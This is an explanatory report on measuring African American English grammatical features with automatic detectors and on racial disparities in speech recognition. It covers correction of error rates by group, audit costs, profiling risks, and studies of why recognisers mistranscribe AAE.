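If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but different prevalence, their precision must differ, unless the detector produces no false positives. For group B to reach a precision of 0.75 at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.03 to about 0.0055. A stricter cut-off for group B would lower that rate but would normally lower recall too.

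Equal recall and equal false positive rates are the more useful pair for comparing how often groups use a feature, because they keep the groups in the right order. A detector that meets both conditions can still understate the difference between groups. On zero copula, the best language model that De Timmerman and colleagues tested found every real case but wrongly flagged 20% of the other segments. If one group had a zero copula in 30% of segments and another in 15%, a detector with those error rates would report 44% and 32%, making the first group's rate look about 38% higher than the second's instead of twice as high.

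### Differences that don't exist

Now suppose both groups use the feature in 10% of their utterances. The false positive rate is still 0.03 for both, but recall is 0.80 for group A and 0.50 for group B. The detector flags 80 + 27 = 107 utterances from group A and 50 + 27 = 77 from group B, so it reports rates of 10.7% and 7.7%.

A researcher could easily mistake that gap for a difference in grammar. Collecting more text would make the mistake more convincing, because with enough utterances the false gap would become statistically significant. Significance tests account for random variation, but not for a detector that consistently misses more in one group.

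When a feature is rare, a small gap between groups in the detector's false positive rate can distort a comparison of how often they use it more than a large gap in recall. A recall gap shifts the comparison by the gap times the feature's prevalence, while a false positive gap shifts it by the gap times the share of utterances without the feature. If the feature occurs in 2% of utterances, a recall gap of 30 percentage points shifts the comparison by only 0.6 points, but a false positive gap of 2 points shifts it by almost 2 points, nearly as much as the true rate.

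### Correcting the measured rate

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can work back to the true rate. Some flags come from real instances that the detector finds, and the rest come from utterances without the feature, so:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

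Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and then dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They refer to recall as sensitivity, and to one minus the false positive rate as specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the estimator separately to each group in a comparison.

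In the example with unequal recall, the correction gives (0.107 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.10 for group A and (0.077 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03) = 0.10 for group B, which removes the false gap between them.

This correction works only with each group's own error rates. If the researcher had tested the detector on a mixed sample and used the average recall of 0.65 for both groups, the corrected rates would be 12.4% and 7.6%. The false gap would then be 4.8 points, larger than the 3.0 points before correction.

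The formula can also return a negative rate, which is impossible, if the measured rate is below the false positive rate. For instance, a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.03 on interviews might flag only 2% of a collection of tweets, which gives a corrected rate of −1.3%. Most likely, the error rates from the interviews don't apply to the tweets. If recall equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero. Such a detector flags both kinds of utterance equally often, so its measured rate doesn't depend on the true rate.

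Uncertain error rates make the corrected rate uncertain too. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women surveyed in East Africa, or 5.3%. The test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 in a separate study, and correcting for these lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

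A study of a rare dialect feature can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher measures the detector's error rates for group B, whose true rate is 2%, on 500 labelled utterances, ten of which contain the feature. The researcher then runs the detector on another 1,000 utterances. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval around the corrected rate would run from below zero to about 4.6%. Running the detector on 100,000 utterances instead would only lower the top of the interval to about 4.0%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

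Masis and colleagues tried two corrections with little success. Both rely on the probability scores that a classifier gives its answers, so the result is not evidence against a correction that uses error rates measured in each group.

### Why errors might differ between groups

Recall could differ between groups because they use the same feature in different kinds of sentence. Suppose a detector finds 90% of zero copulas before a verb ("he singing") and 50% of those before a noun or adjective ("she tall"). Its recall would be 0.82 for a group with 80% of its zero copulas before verbs, and 0.62 for a group with 30%. Detectors do find some forms more easily than others, as the search patterns for zero copula showed, but whether groups of AAE speakers differ enough in their mix of forms to matter is conjecture.

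Regional grammar could also affect false positives. De Timmerman and colleagues found that language models sometimes labelled "it was four of us" as a zero copula. Speakers who often use "it" in place of "there" might therefore receive more wrong flags, but nobody seems to have compared the rates. Demszky and colleagues also say that the list of features itself may suit some communities within a dialect better than others. They add that this bias is easier to notice and correct in an explicit list than in a classifier that learns from a large collection of text.

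Longer answers can lead to more wrong flags even when the detector treats every sentence alike. De Timmerman and colleagues tested the classifier by Masis and colleagues on segments of five turns. They split each turn into sentences and used the highest score in the segment, so a segment with more sentences is more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of sentences independently, it would wrongly flag about 10% of segments with ten sentences and 26% of segments with thirty. A researcher could mistake talkative speakers for speakers who use more dialect features. Comparing rates per sentence avoids this problem.

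Many detectors depend on taggers, and the taggers that Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard tested in 2015 made more errors on tweets with AAE spellings than on other tweets. That comparison was between AAE and other English, so it doesn't show that a feature detector works better for some AAE speakers than for others. Still, younger speakers or people in a particular city may well use spellings that a tagger handles badly.

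Transcribers can introduce differences too. If one archive's transcribers add a third-person -s that speakers left out and another's don't, speakers in the first archive will seem to use the feature less, however good the detector is. Punctuation may also matter. Porwal and colleagues found that, when GPT-4o-mini had examples in its prompt, the odds of its reporting habitual "be" were about 2.6 times as high for disjointed or unusually punctuated sentences. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 30% on tidy sentences would become about 53% on untidy ones. Two groups could then get different results because different people transcribed their interviews.

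Automatic transcripts add another source of uneven errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that recognition errors varied with the presence of AAE features and with the speaker's age, but found no significant effect of gender. A detector run on these transcripts can't find a feature that the recogniser has removed, so it would probably miss more features in the groups whose speech the recogniser handles worst. However, the study didn't test a feature detector.

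Topic can badly mislead a classifier that classifies whole documents. Demszky and colleagues trained one to distinguish transcripts of Indian and American English, and it classified every test transcript correctly. But when they used its scores to rank the Indian transcripts by how many dialect features they contained, the correlation with human labels was −0.17. The classifier had evidently learned something other than grammar, and they suggest topics or names. Classifiers trained on individual features ranked the transcripts much better, though they might still respond somewhat to topic, particularly if all the training examples of a feature are about similar things.

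Small training sets make several of these problems more likely. Masis and colleagues started with five sentences per feature, too few to cover the verbs, topics and sentence types used in every region and age group. More varied examples might even out the errors, but testing this would require error rates for each group.

### What existing studies say about groups

A search found no published figures for the precision or recall of AAE feature detectors broken down by speakers' region, age, gender or class. Such figures may still exist, but several of the main studies don't include them. De Timmerman and colleagues, Porwal and colleagues, and Dunlap and McCoy all pool their speakers, and so do Masis and colleagues when they check the 100 highest-scoring utterances for each AAE feature.

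The test sets are too small to show whether a detector's errors fall evenly on speakers. De Timmerman and colleagues had only 12 segments with habitual "be". If six came from men and six from women, and a detector found five of the six from women, the 95% interval for its recall on women would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. Such data would be consistent with almost any difference in recall between men and women.

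The best indirect evidence comes from Masis and colleagues, who used their classifier to repeat three studies in which linguists had hand-labelled parts of CORAAL. They counted the classifier's positive labels for each speaker, without correcting for errors, and compared the patterns with the published ones.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues labelled 35 grammatical features in 150 utterances. In both their labels and the classifier's, the features were least frequent in Rochester, more frequent in Washington, DC, and most frequent in Princeville, North Carolina, and men used them less than women. In a 2019 study of three features in 14,506 utterances, Cukor-Avila and Balcazar noticed that people of the same age differed considerably. The classifier's counts supported this, since they varied more among speakers within an age group than between the averages of the age groups.

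The third study, by Grieser in 2019, covered 14 features in 18,553 utterances. It found that older speakers and those of higher socioeconomic status used fewer features, and the classifier reproduced this finding. Grieser also found that men used slightly more features than women. The classifier's results matched this when Masis and colleagues included all 17 of their features or the whole of CORAAL, but not when they used only Grieser's features and utterances.

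Masis and colleagues suggest that small samples can skew such results. This is plausible, because the hand-labelled studies by Koenecke and Grieser also point in opposite directions on gender. Alternatively, the classifier may make different errors on men and women. Grieser's gender difference was weak, so even slightly uneven errors could have hidden it. Without error rates for each gender, we can't tell from the replication which explanation is right.

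Ranking groups correctly is also a fairly easy test for a detector to pass. In the first worked example, the detector did so even though it shrank a fivefold difference to 2.4-fold. Uneven errors reverse the order only if they are large compared with the true difference. For example, suppose a feature occurs in 10% of one group's utterances and 8% of another's, and recall is 0.50 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. With a false positive rate of 0.03 for both groups, the detector would report 7.7% and 9.2%, reversing the order. The replications make it less likely that uneven errors explain the main regional, age and class patterns in CORAAL, but they are weak evidence about small differences or the exact size of any difference.

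### Mapping features on Twitter

In *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter*, Masis, Eggleston and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of classifier to search for 18 features in a much larger collection of 224 million tweets with location data, posted across the United States between May 2011 and April 2015. (The figure in their conference slides is 227 million.) They wanted to test the old assumption, which grew out of research in inner cities, that AAE is the same everywhere.

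For each census tract, a small area used in US population statistics, they calculated the percentage of tweets that contained each feature. They converted these percentages to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a tract is above or below the average. They then used principal components analysis to combine the 18 z-scores into one score for each tract, based on the pattern the features had most in common. They interpret this score as a measure of the general use of AAE grammar.

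The score had a correlation of 0.79 with the African American share of a tract's population and −0.39 with income, according to the slides by Masis, Eggleston and colleagues. Scores were also higher further south. To compare regions more fairly, the researchers looked at tracts where African Americans made up 15% to 25% of the population:

| Region | Average score, metropolitan tracts | Average score, other tracts |
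|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Midwest | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| South | 1.34 | 2.62 |

The rural South stands out, and its average is based on 494 tracts. The rural averages for the Northeast and Midwest are less reliable because they are based on only 32 and 60 tracts. The researchers also report more AAE grammar in communities where Black and Hispanic people live in close contact. The share of Mexican residents had almost no correlation with the score by itself (−0.04), but it had a small positive association once the analysis controlled for the African American share.

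Neither the abstract nor the slides give the classifiers' error rates on tweets, but z-scores remove errors that are the same everywhere. If recall and the false positive rate were the same in every tract, each measured rate would equal a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the true rate. Converting to z-scores cancels both, so even a poor detector would produce the right map, apart from random variation. The map could be wrong if the errors vary from place to place, for example because people in some areas use spellings that cause more false positives.

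Another possible explanation for the high scores in the rural South is that white Southerners wrote some of the tweets. They also use many of the features found in AAE, and at least three quarters of residents in the tracts in the table are not African American. Flagging their tweets would be correct, but it would weaken the conclusion that the rural South is a centre of AAE. Labelling a random sample of flagged tweets would reveal wrong flags, but not who wrote the tweets.

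### How to audit a detector, and what it costs

An audit of a detector for differences between groups could follow these steps:

1. Choose the groups and features in advance, then draw utterances at random from many speakers in each group.
2. Have at least two people label the utterances without seeing the detector's answers or, if possible, the speaker's group. At least one of them should speak AAE.
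3. Run the detector and calculate its recall, false positive rate and precision for each group, with confidence intervals.
4. Correct each group's measured rate using its own error rates, and check whether the original conclusion still holds.

Hiding the detector's output matters because annotators who see a flag may look harder for the feature. Annotators' mistakes can also differ between groups of speakers, for example if they know one region's speech better than another's. The audit would then attribute human errors to the detector.

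Recall is the expensive part. The number of real instances needed to estimate it with 95% confidence is roughly:

1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

For a recall of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05 either way, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 instances in each group. The rarer the feature, the more utterances annotators have to label to find that many:

| Share of utterances with the feature | Random utterances to label per group |
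|---|---|
| 10% | 2,460 |
| 5% | 4,920 |
| 2% | 12,300 |
| 0.3% | 82,000 |

One annotator would need about 34 hours to label 12,300 utterances at ten seconds each, and longer if they listened to the recordings. Auditing four regions at that prevalence would mean labelling 49,200 utterances, nearly a third of the version of CORAAL that Masis and colleagues used. The prevalence in the last row is close to the rate at which Dunlap and McCoy's detector flagged habitual "be" in CORAAL. Their whole collection has 109,234 sentences, so random sampling couldn't supply enough sentences for even two groups.

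These figures also understate how many instances an audit needs. If recall for each of two groups is uncertain by 0.05 either way, the difference between them is uncertain by about 0.07, so the audit might not distinguish a recall of 0.80 from one of 0.75. Instances from the same speaker also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than instances from different people. With ten instances per speaker and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, an audit would need about 467 instances per group instead of 246. Using more speakers, with fewer instances from each, reduces the number needed.

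The false positive rate can be measured with a much smaller sample. A sample of 12,300 utterances contains about 12,000 without the feature, enough to estimate a false positive rate of 0.03 to within about 0.003. About 1,100 utterances without the feature would give a margin of 0.01. A smaller audit can therefore still be useful for rare features, where false positives cause most of the error in comparisons.

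When a feature always includes a particular word, annotators can check only the sentences that contain it. For habitual "be", these are the sentences with "be" or an alternative spelling. In Previlon and colleagues' CORAAL sample, 11% of the instances of "be" were habitual. At that rate, annotators would find 246 habitual cases by checking about 2,200 instances, rather than reading 82,000 sentences. The CORAAL sample has just enough habitual cases to compare two groups of equal size.

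Zero copula has no such word, but annotators can concentrate on utterances where a missed case is likely. In group B from the first example, the detector misses four real cases among about 955 unflagged utterances, so random checking would find about one in every 239. If all four were among the 100 unflagged utterances with the highest scores, checking those would find one in every 25. The annotators would still have to label a random sample of the rest, so that the estimate includes real cases with low scores, and weight each utterance correctly when calculating recall.

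If an audit finds lower recall for one group, developers can add training examples from that group, and researchers can correct their counts. Developers could also set a different cut-off for each group, but this would require identifying or estimating which group each person belongs to.

### Profiling and surveillance

Some proposals to serve AAE speakers better depend on guessing a user's dialect. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022) suggests a speech recogniser that would estimate a user's dialect density from a small amount of speech and adjust to them. This could reduce errors for people whose speech is now recognised poorly. But if a company stored the estimate under the user's name, others could use it to guess the person's race or class.

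Demszky and colleagues warn that people could use dialect detectors to profile individuals, because some dialects correlate with ethnicity or country of origin. Masis and colleagues give a similar warning, as do Porwal and colleagues. None of them describes a case of anyone using a feature detector this way, so their warnings show that the risk is plausible but not how common such profiling is.

Demszky and colleagues also describe a less obvious danger, the use of dialect features to predict something else. Certain features might correlate with low income, for example, and so help a lender's model predict missed payments. Including those features could make the model seem more accurate overall while penalising a well-paid applicant for saying "she tall".

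Inferring a person's race from grammar is unreliable, and better detectors won't fix that. Blodgett and colleagues point out that some African Americans don't speak AAE and some people from other groups do. People also speak differently in different situations, so one conversation may be a poor guide to the next. The strong correlation in the Twitter study is between areas' average scores and their populations, which doesn't mean that a score can identify a single author's race.

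The problem of rare cases applies here too. Suppose a program flagged 80% of African American authors and 5% of all others. If 14% of the authors were African American, 28% of the people flagged would not be African American. If only 5% of the authors were African American, that share would rise to more than half.

These errors offer little protection, however. Someone wrongly profiled can suffer the same harm as someone correctly profiled. A detector would also tend to be more accurate with more text per person, and many social media accounts contain hundreds of posts. Photographs, names and addresses often give stronger clues to race than grammar does, so detecting grammar probably adds the most risk for people who write anonymously.

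Keeping detectors secret would do little to prevent misuse. Masis and colleagues have already released theirs, and anyone can ask a commercial language model to label the same features. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a detector works equally well for different speakers, or to use one to test other systems for bias.

The more useful safeguard is to control what researchers and companies keep. Linguists comparing regions and auditors measuring errors both need rates for groups. They may have to process individual utterances, but they don't have to publish a score for a named person or keep one after the analysis. An adaptive speech recogniser does need an estimate for each user, but it could make one with the user's consent and delete it at the end of the session. With those limits, the benefits for research and auditing seem to justify using detectors. The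 case for using them to make decisions about individuals is much weaker, because grammar is a poor guide to a person's race or circumstances.

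## Testing speech recognition on speakers of African American English

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, which a feature detector may then have to work from. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that five commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers. Later researchers have looked for the causes in pronunciation, grammar and the predictability of words, but they disagree about which matters most. Few have published figures for current systems.

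### Measuring the errors

Researchers score a recogniser by comparing its transcript with a reference transcript that a person wrote. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "he a pastor at the church down there" and the recogniser transcribes this as "he is a pastor at church down their". It inserts "is", deletes "the" and substitutes "their" for "there". The reference has eight words, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/8, or 0.375. All three errors count equally, although only the inserted "is" removes a feature of AAE.

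Before counting errors, researchers clean both transcripts so that differences in spelling don't count. Koenecke and colleagues removed punctuation, expletives and fillers such as "um", and rewrote "gonna" as "going to". These choices affect the score. Mei and Choi (2026), who study recognisers used by people with the language disorder aphasia, propose scoring several cleaned versions of each transcript, for instance with and without false starts.

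The reference transcript also affects the WER. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL, one from the corpus and three from commercial services. When one human transcript was scored against another, the WER ranged from about 10% to 20%. A recogniser's WER could shift by 5 percentage points depending on the reference. If different teams transcribed the AAE and MAE recordings, a WER gap of a few points could come from differences between the transcribers.

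A fair test needs recordings that differ in little besides dialect. Researchers can match speakers' age and gender and the length of the clips. Region, topic and sound quality are harder to match, because AAE and MAE recordings usually come from separate projects. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this problem confounding by provenance.

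Utterance length can greatly affect the error rate. *Decoding disparities* reports that an Amazon recogniser, tested on recordings of nurses and home-care patients, had a WER of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The rates differed mainly because the software assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues used interviews with 73 Black speakers from CORAAL and 42 white speakers from a similar collection, Voices of California. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each snippet's speaker was to be Black, based on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, and paired Black and white speakers' snippets that had nearly equal estimates. This propensity-score matching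 gave them 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the highest (0.45 and 0.23), with Amazon, Google and IBM in between. Transcripts were badly garbled, with a WER above 0.5, for 23% of snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of snippets from white speakers. The average WER was 0.41 for Black men, 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women.

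To find out whether dialect explained the errors, a linguist measured dialect density (dialect features per word) in 150 snippets, 50 from each of the three CORAAL locations. The features included pronunciation as well as grammar. For example, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has 13 words and five features, a density of 0.38. Two of the five features, the completive "done" and the missing plural -s on "name", are grammatical.

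| Location | Speakers | Recordings | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 2004, cassette | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 2016, digital | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 2016, digital | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| Sacramento, California | white | 2014, digital | not measured | 0.18 |
| Humboldt County, California | white | 2017, digital | not measured | 0.15 |

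The Rochester speakers used few AAE features, and the recognisers transcribed their speech almost as accurately as that of the white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the systems had trouble with the dialect, whatever the speaker's race, although only 13 people came from Rochester. Poor sound may have added to the errors in Princeville, where the interviewers used cassette tape. It is less likely to explain the gap between Washington and Rochester, since both sets of recordings are digital and from the same year. All the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers were from the East, so the study can't rule out some effect of region.

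Koenecke and colleagues then looked for phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206 matched utterances.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

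The words were identical, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain these gaps. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers' acoustic models, which match sounds to words, were mainly responsible. But the test included only phrases that a white speaker had also said, which would exclude nearly all phrases with distinctive AAE grammar. It therefore shows that pronunciation alone can cause a large gap, but doesn't rule out that grammar widens it.

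They tested grammar separately with language models, which predict the next word in a text. They used public models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 because the commercial systems' own were secret. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable options the model has for each next word, so a lower figure means more predictable text. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. This does not rule out grammar as a cause of the recognition errors, because the Black speakers also used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), and a smaller vocabulary generally makes text easier to predict.

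Sentences with a zero copula gave the opposite result. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and "where they from" had 570, compared with 20 for "where are they from". An average over roughly 100,000 words can hide a strong preference for MAE in an infrequent construction.

### Tests of newer systems

In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested four models that had learned from large amounts of audio without transcripts. They built a speech recogniser on each model using 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, then ran it on 922 matched utterances in each of two varieties, African American English (AAE) and Mainstream American English (MAE). The best recogniser, based on Microsoft's WavLM, had a word error rate of 28.1% on AAE and 21.3% on MAE. The gap averaged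 12.5 percentage points across the four recognisers.

Some of that gap may come from differences in recording quality. The white speakers sat in a sound-attenuated booth, and their clips scored 3.00 out of 5 on one automatic rating of sound quality, compared with 2.29 for the CORAAL clips. But the difference between the two sets of recordings can't explain why WER also rose with dialect density within CORAAL, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61.

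The most recent broad test, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), covers varieties of English other than AAE. It ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER, which makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent. Average gaps ranged from 9 to 26 points, and the gap shrank significantly over the years in only two datasets. Error rates for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points between generations of systems. Despite these limits, the study is good evidence against assuming that newer systems have closed such gaps.

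Developers may not notice these setbacks because they seldom test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, and only 12 took any account of accent diversity.

In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram on AAE speech from a collection of more than 200 hours. They report that several commercial systems had a higher WER on this speech than on general benchmarks, but their summary gives no figures. Because the general benchmarks contain different recordings, this is weaker evidence than a matched test. The WERs of 0.35 and 0.19 remain the best-known measurement, but they describe products from about 2019 and can't be quoted as error rates for current ones.

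It is also not settled that systems do worst on Black men. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a test of MAE, AAE, Chicano English and Spanglish in which systems did worst on women who spoke the minority dialects. In the 2020 sample, the Black men also used more AAE features than the Black women, with densities of 0.13 and 0.096. Differences in accuracy between men and women may therefore depend on who was recorded.

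### Pronunciation

Speakers of AAE often drop the last consonant when a word ends in a group of them, so "test" sounds like "tes". Linguists call this consonant cluster reduction, and it also occurs in other dialects. A shortened word has more neighbours (words that differ from it by one sound), which gives a recogniser more chances to pick the wrong word. "Tes" has 21 neighbours, including "guess" and "ten".

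*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* measured the effect in interviews with 68 people from Washington, DC, recorded in 1968 and 1969. The recogniser was wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook model from 2020. A separate program labelled whether each speaker had reduced the cluster or said "-in'" for "-ing". Cluster reduction raised the WER by about 3 percentage points, and "-in'" by 3 to 4. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and random mistakes in them would make the effects look smaller than they are.

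These small effects raise the question of whether a recogniser loses the dropped consonant altogether. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, looked for traces of it inside small versions of the two models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers that each model computes from the sound. They trained one probe on words in which the speaker had dropped the final "t" or "d" after an "n", using only the numbers for the "n". On fully pronounced words from other speakers, it distinguished "nt" from "nd" with a peak accuracy of 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. When the researchers shuffled the labels, probes scored only 46% to 53%.

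The models evidently keep information that could help them recover the full word, but that information may not be about the consonant itself. The models process the whole utterance, and common words can appear in both the training and the test data, so a probe might succeed by recognising the word. Mojarad and Tang did not measure WER, so their results don't show how often the recognisers use this information.

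In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial systems on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. Recruiting from one region removed the main weakness of the 2020 study. The average WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, although IBM's system scored 21% for both. Scott and colleagues attribute the gap chiefly to two vowel patterns, keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct and pronouncing "pin" and "pen" alike. Consonant cluster reduction was slightly less common among the African American speakers than the white speakers, so it is an unlikely cause of the gap in this sample.

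The paper's evidence for vowels is weak. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and at most 13 of them coincided with cluster reduction or either vowel pattern. The paper concludes that pronunciation matters more than grammar, but its speakers only read single words in the frame "write ... today", so AAE grammar could not appear in the recordings. The systems date from 2022, so the study does not test 2025 products.

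### Grammar

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, directly tested recognition of one grammatical feature, habitual "be". They found 376 cases of it and 2,974 of ordinary "be" in CORAAL, and ran the recordings through Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open system from Mozilla. A transcript counted as correct only if it kept the right kind of "be". Transcribing "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30" was an error because it changed a habit into a statement about the future.

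| Sound given to the system | Google, ordinary "be" | Google, habitual "be" | DeepSpeech, ordinary "be" | DeepSpeech, habitual "be" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utterance | 71.6% | 32.7% | 39.2% | 8.0% |
| The speaker's whole turn | 76.9% | 28.5% | 49.3% | 14.9% |

More context helped Google's system with ordinary "be" but made it slightly worse at habitual "be". A plausible reason is that context helps a recogniser choose a likely phrase, and the system's training had made "I'll be" far more likely than "I be". Both systems remained significantly worse at habitual "be" after Martin and Tang allowed for speaking speed, background noise, the amount of context and errors in other words.

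Errors were also more common in words near habitual "be" than in words near ordinary "be". In single utterances, Google's word error rate for the words before "be" was 0.55 when it was habitual and 0.37 when it was ordinary. For the words after it, the rates were 0.48 and 0.35. One wrong word can make the next one harder to predict, so a single grammatical feature can cause several errors.

Some of the training data is public, so researchers can check it for the likely cause. *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) compared CORAAL with Switchboard, Fisher, TIMIT and LibriSpeech, four collections that developers use to train and test recognisers. Habitual "be" was far rarer in all four than in CORAAL, and it occurred with a narrower range of neighbouring words. DeepSpeech's training data included three of the four. A system trained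 on few examples of a construction has little basis for choosing it over a common phrase that sounds similar.

### Predictable words

A separate language model can help a recogniser choose between words that sound alike. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, adding one to wav2vec 2.0 reduced errors on the words under study from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of errors that came from confusing a word with a similar-sounding one fell from 7.9% to 3.3%. But the language model was trained on transcripts that included the test interviews, so it would probably help less with new speakers. Even without it, these confusions made up less than a tenth of the errors, so they explain only a small part of the problem.

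A language model trained mainly on MAE may help a recogniser with sounds but make it worse at transcribing AAE grammar, as the perplexity of "he a pastor" suggests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six more recent open language models on text and found that they still favoured MAE continuations, even after a passage in AAE. Negative concord was among the features that triggered this preference most strongly. These models did not process speech, but modern recognisers also learn which word sequences are likely, even when they have no separate language model.

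### How much grammar adds to the gap

The studies disagree partly because Koenecke and colleagues explain the average error rate over all words, while Martin and Tang explain what happens to one rare feature. The 150 snippets with measured dialect density contained an average of 47 words, 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features. If every grammatical feature caused one extra error, these features would add 0.5/47 to the WER, or about 1 percentage point. If each also caused errors in two neighbouring words, the total would be about 3 points, compared with a gap of 16 points between Black and white speakers.

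Pronunciation therefore probably accounts for much more of the 2020 gap than grammar does, though differences in region and recording may contribute. Grammatical errors still matter, because a WER of 0.05 would look excellent even if the system got every habitual "be" in an interview wrong.

### Features that disappear from the transcript

When a speech recogniser transcribes "she tall" as "she's tall", a text detector can't find the zero copula in the transcript. The transcript reads as fluent English, so users can't tell from it that the recogniser added a word.

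A detector run on a speech recogniser's transcripts misses the cases the recogniser dropped as well as those it fails to detect. Google's 2020 system kept about 33% of habitual "be" in single utterances, so a detector that finds 90% of the cases in the transcripts would find about 0.33 × 0.90, or 30%, of those in the speech. To correct the count, the user has to measure recall against the audio, because error rates measured on human transcripts leave out the recogniser's errors.

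Speech recognisers can also add grammatical features to a transcript that the speaker never used. If a recogniser misses a quiet "is" in "he is tall", the transcript shows a zero copula. This can happen to a speaker of any dialect and would raise the detector's false positive rate.

Few direct measurements exist for grammatical features other than habitual "be". Chang and colleagues found that their four models inserted the ending "-s" 1,268 times in CORAAL and 711 times in the MAE recordings, and interpret this as the models supplying endings that AAE speakers had left out. The raw counts exaggerate the difference. If they come from the matched samples (4.0 hours of AAE and 3.3 hours of MAE), the rate per hour was about 1.5 times as high for AAE. The models' overall WER was also about 1.4 times as high for AAE. Much of the excess could therefore reflect more errors of every kind.

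Heuser and colleagues wrote 17 tests for grammatical differences between AAE and MAE and applied them to every pair of transcripts, including two transcripts generated by machines. Grammar was the second-largest of the three sources of difference they examined, after choices such as whether to include "um" and repeated words. It made up a particularly high share of the differences between CORAAL's own transcripts and those from the recogniser of Rev, a transcription company. The tests can't show which transcript matches the audio, but linguists familiar with AAE had checked CORAAL's transcripts in several stages. Heuser and colleagues therefore expect those to be more faithful and suspect that Rev's system standardises grammar.

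The system may have learned to add "is" from the people who transcribed its training data. Rev trained it on transcripts by its own workers, whom it instructs in a style guide to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For "he a pastor", those two instructions conflict. If a transcriber writes "he's a pastor", the recogniser learns to add a verb the speaker didn't say. If testers then use similar transcripts as the reference, they count the added "is" as correct and mark a more faithful system wrong. Human transcribers, including the Philadelphia court reporters, make such changes, so a low WER is reassuring only if someone has checked that the reference preserves the speaker's grammar.

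Heuser and colleagues suggest letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps the speaker's grammar or converts it to MAE. Someone who wants readable meeting notes might accept the conversion, but a linguist or a court needs the original wording.

### New training data and fine-tuning

Developers can reduce the gap by adding AAE to the training data. Chang and colleagues cite a project that used a dialect classifier to find AAE in a large collection of untranscribed speech, then trained a recogniser on machine transcripts of it. This reduced the gap between the groups by 38.5%, which would shrink a 16-point gap to about 10 points. The method avoids the cost of human transcription, but the new training data would lack any grammar that the first recogniser failed to transcribe.

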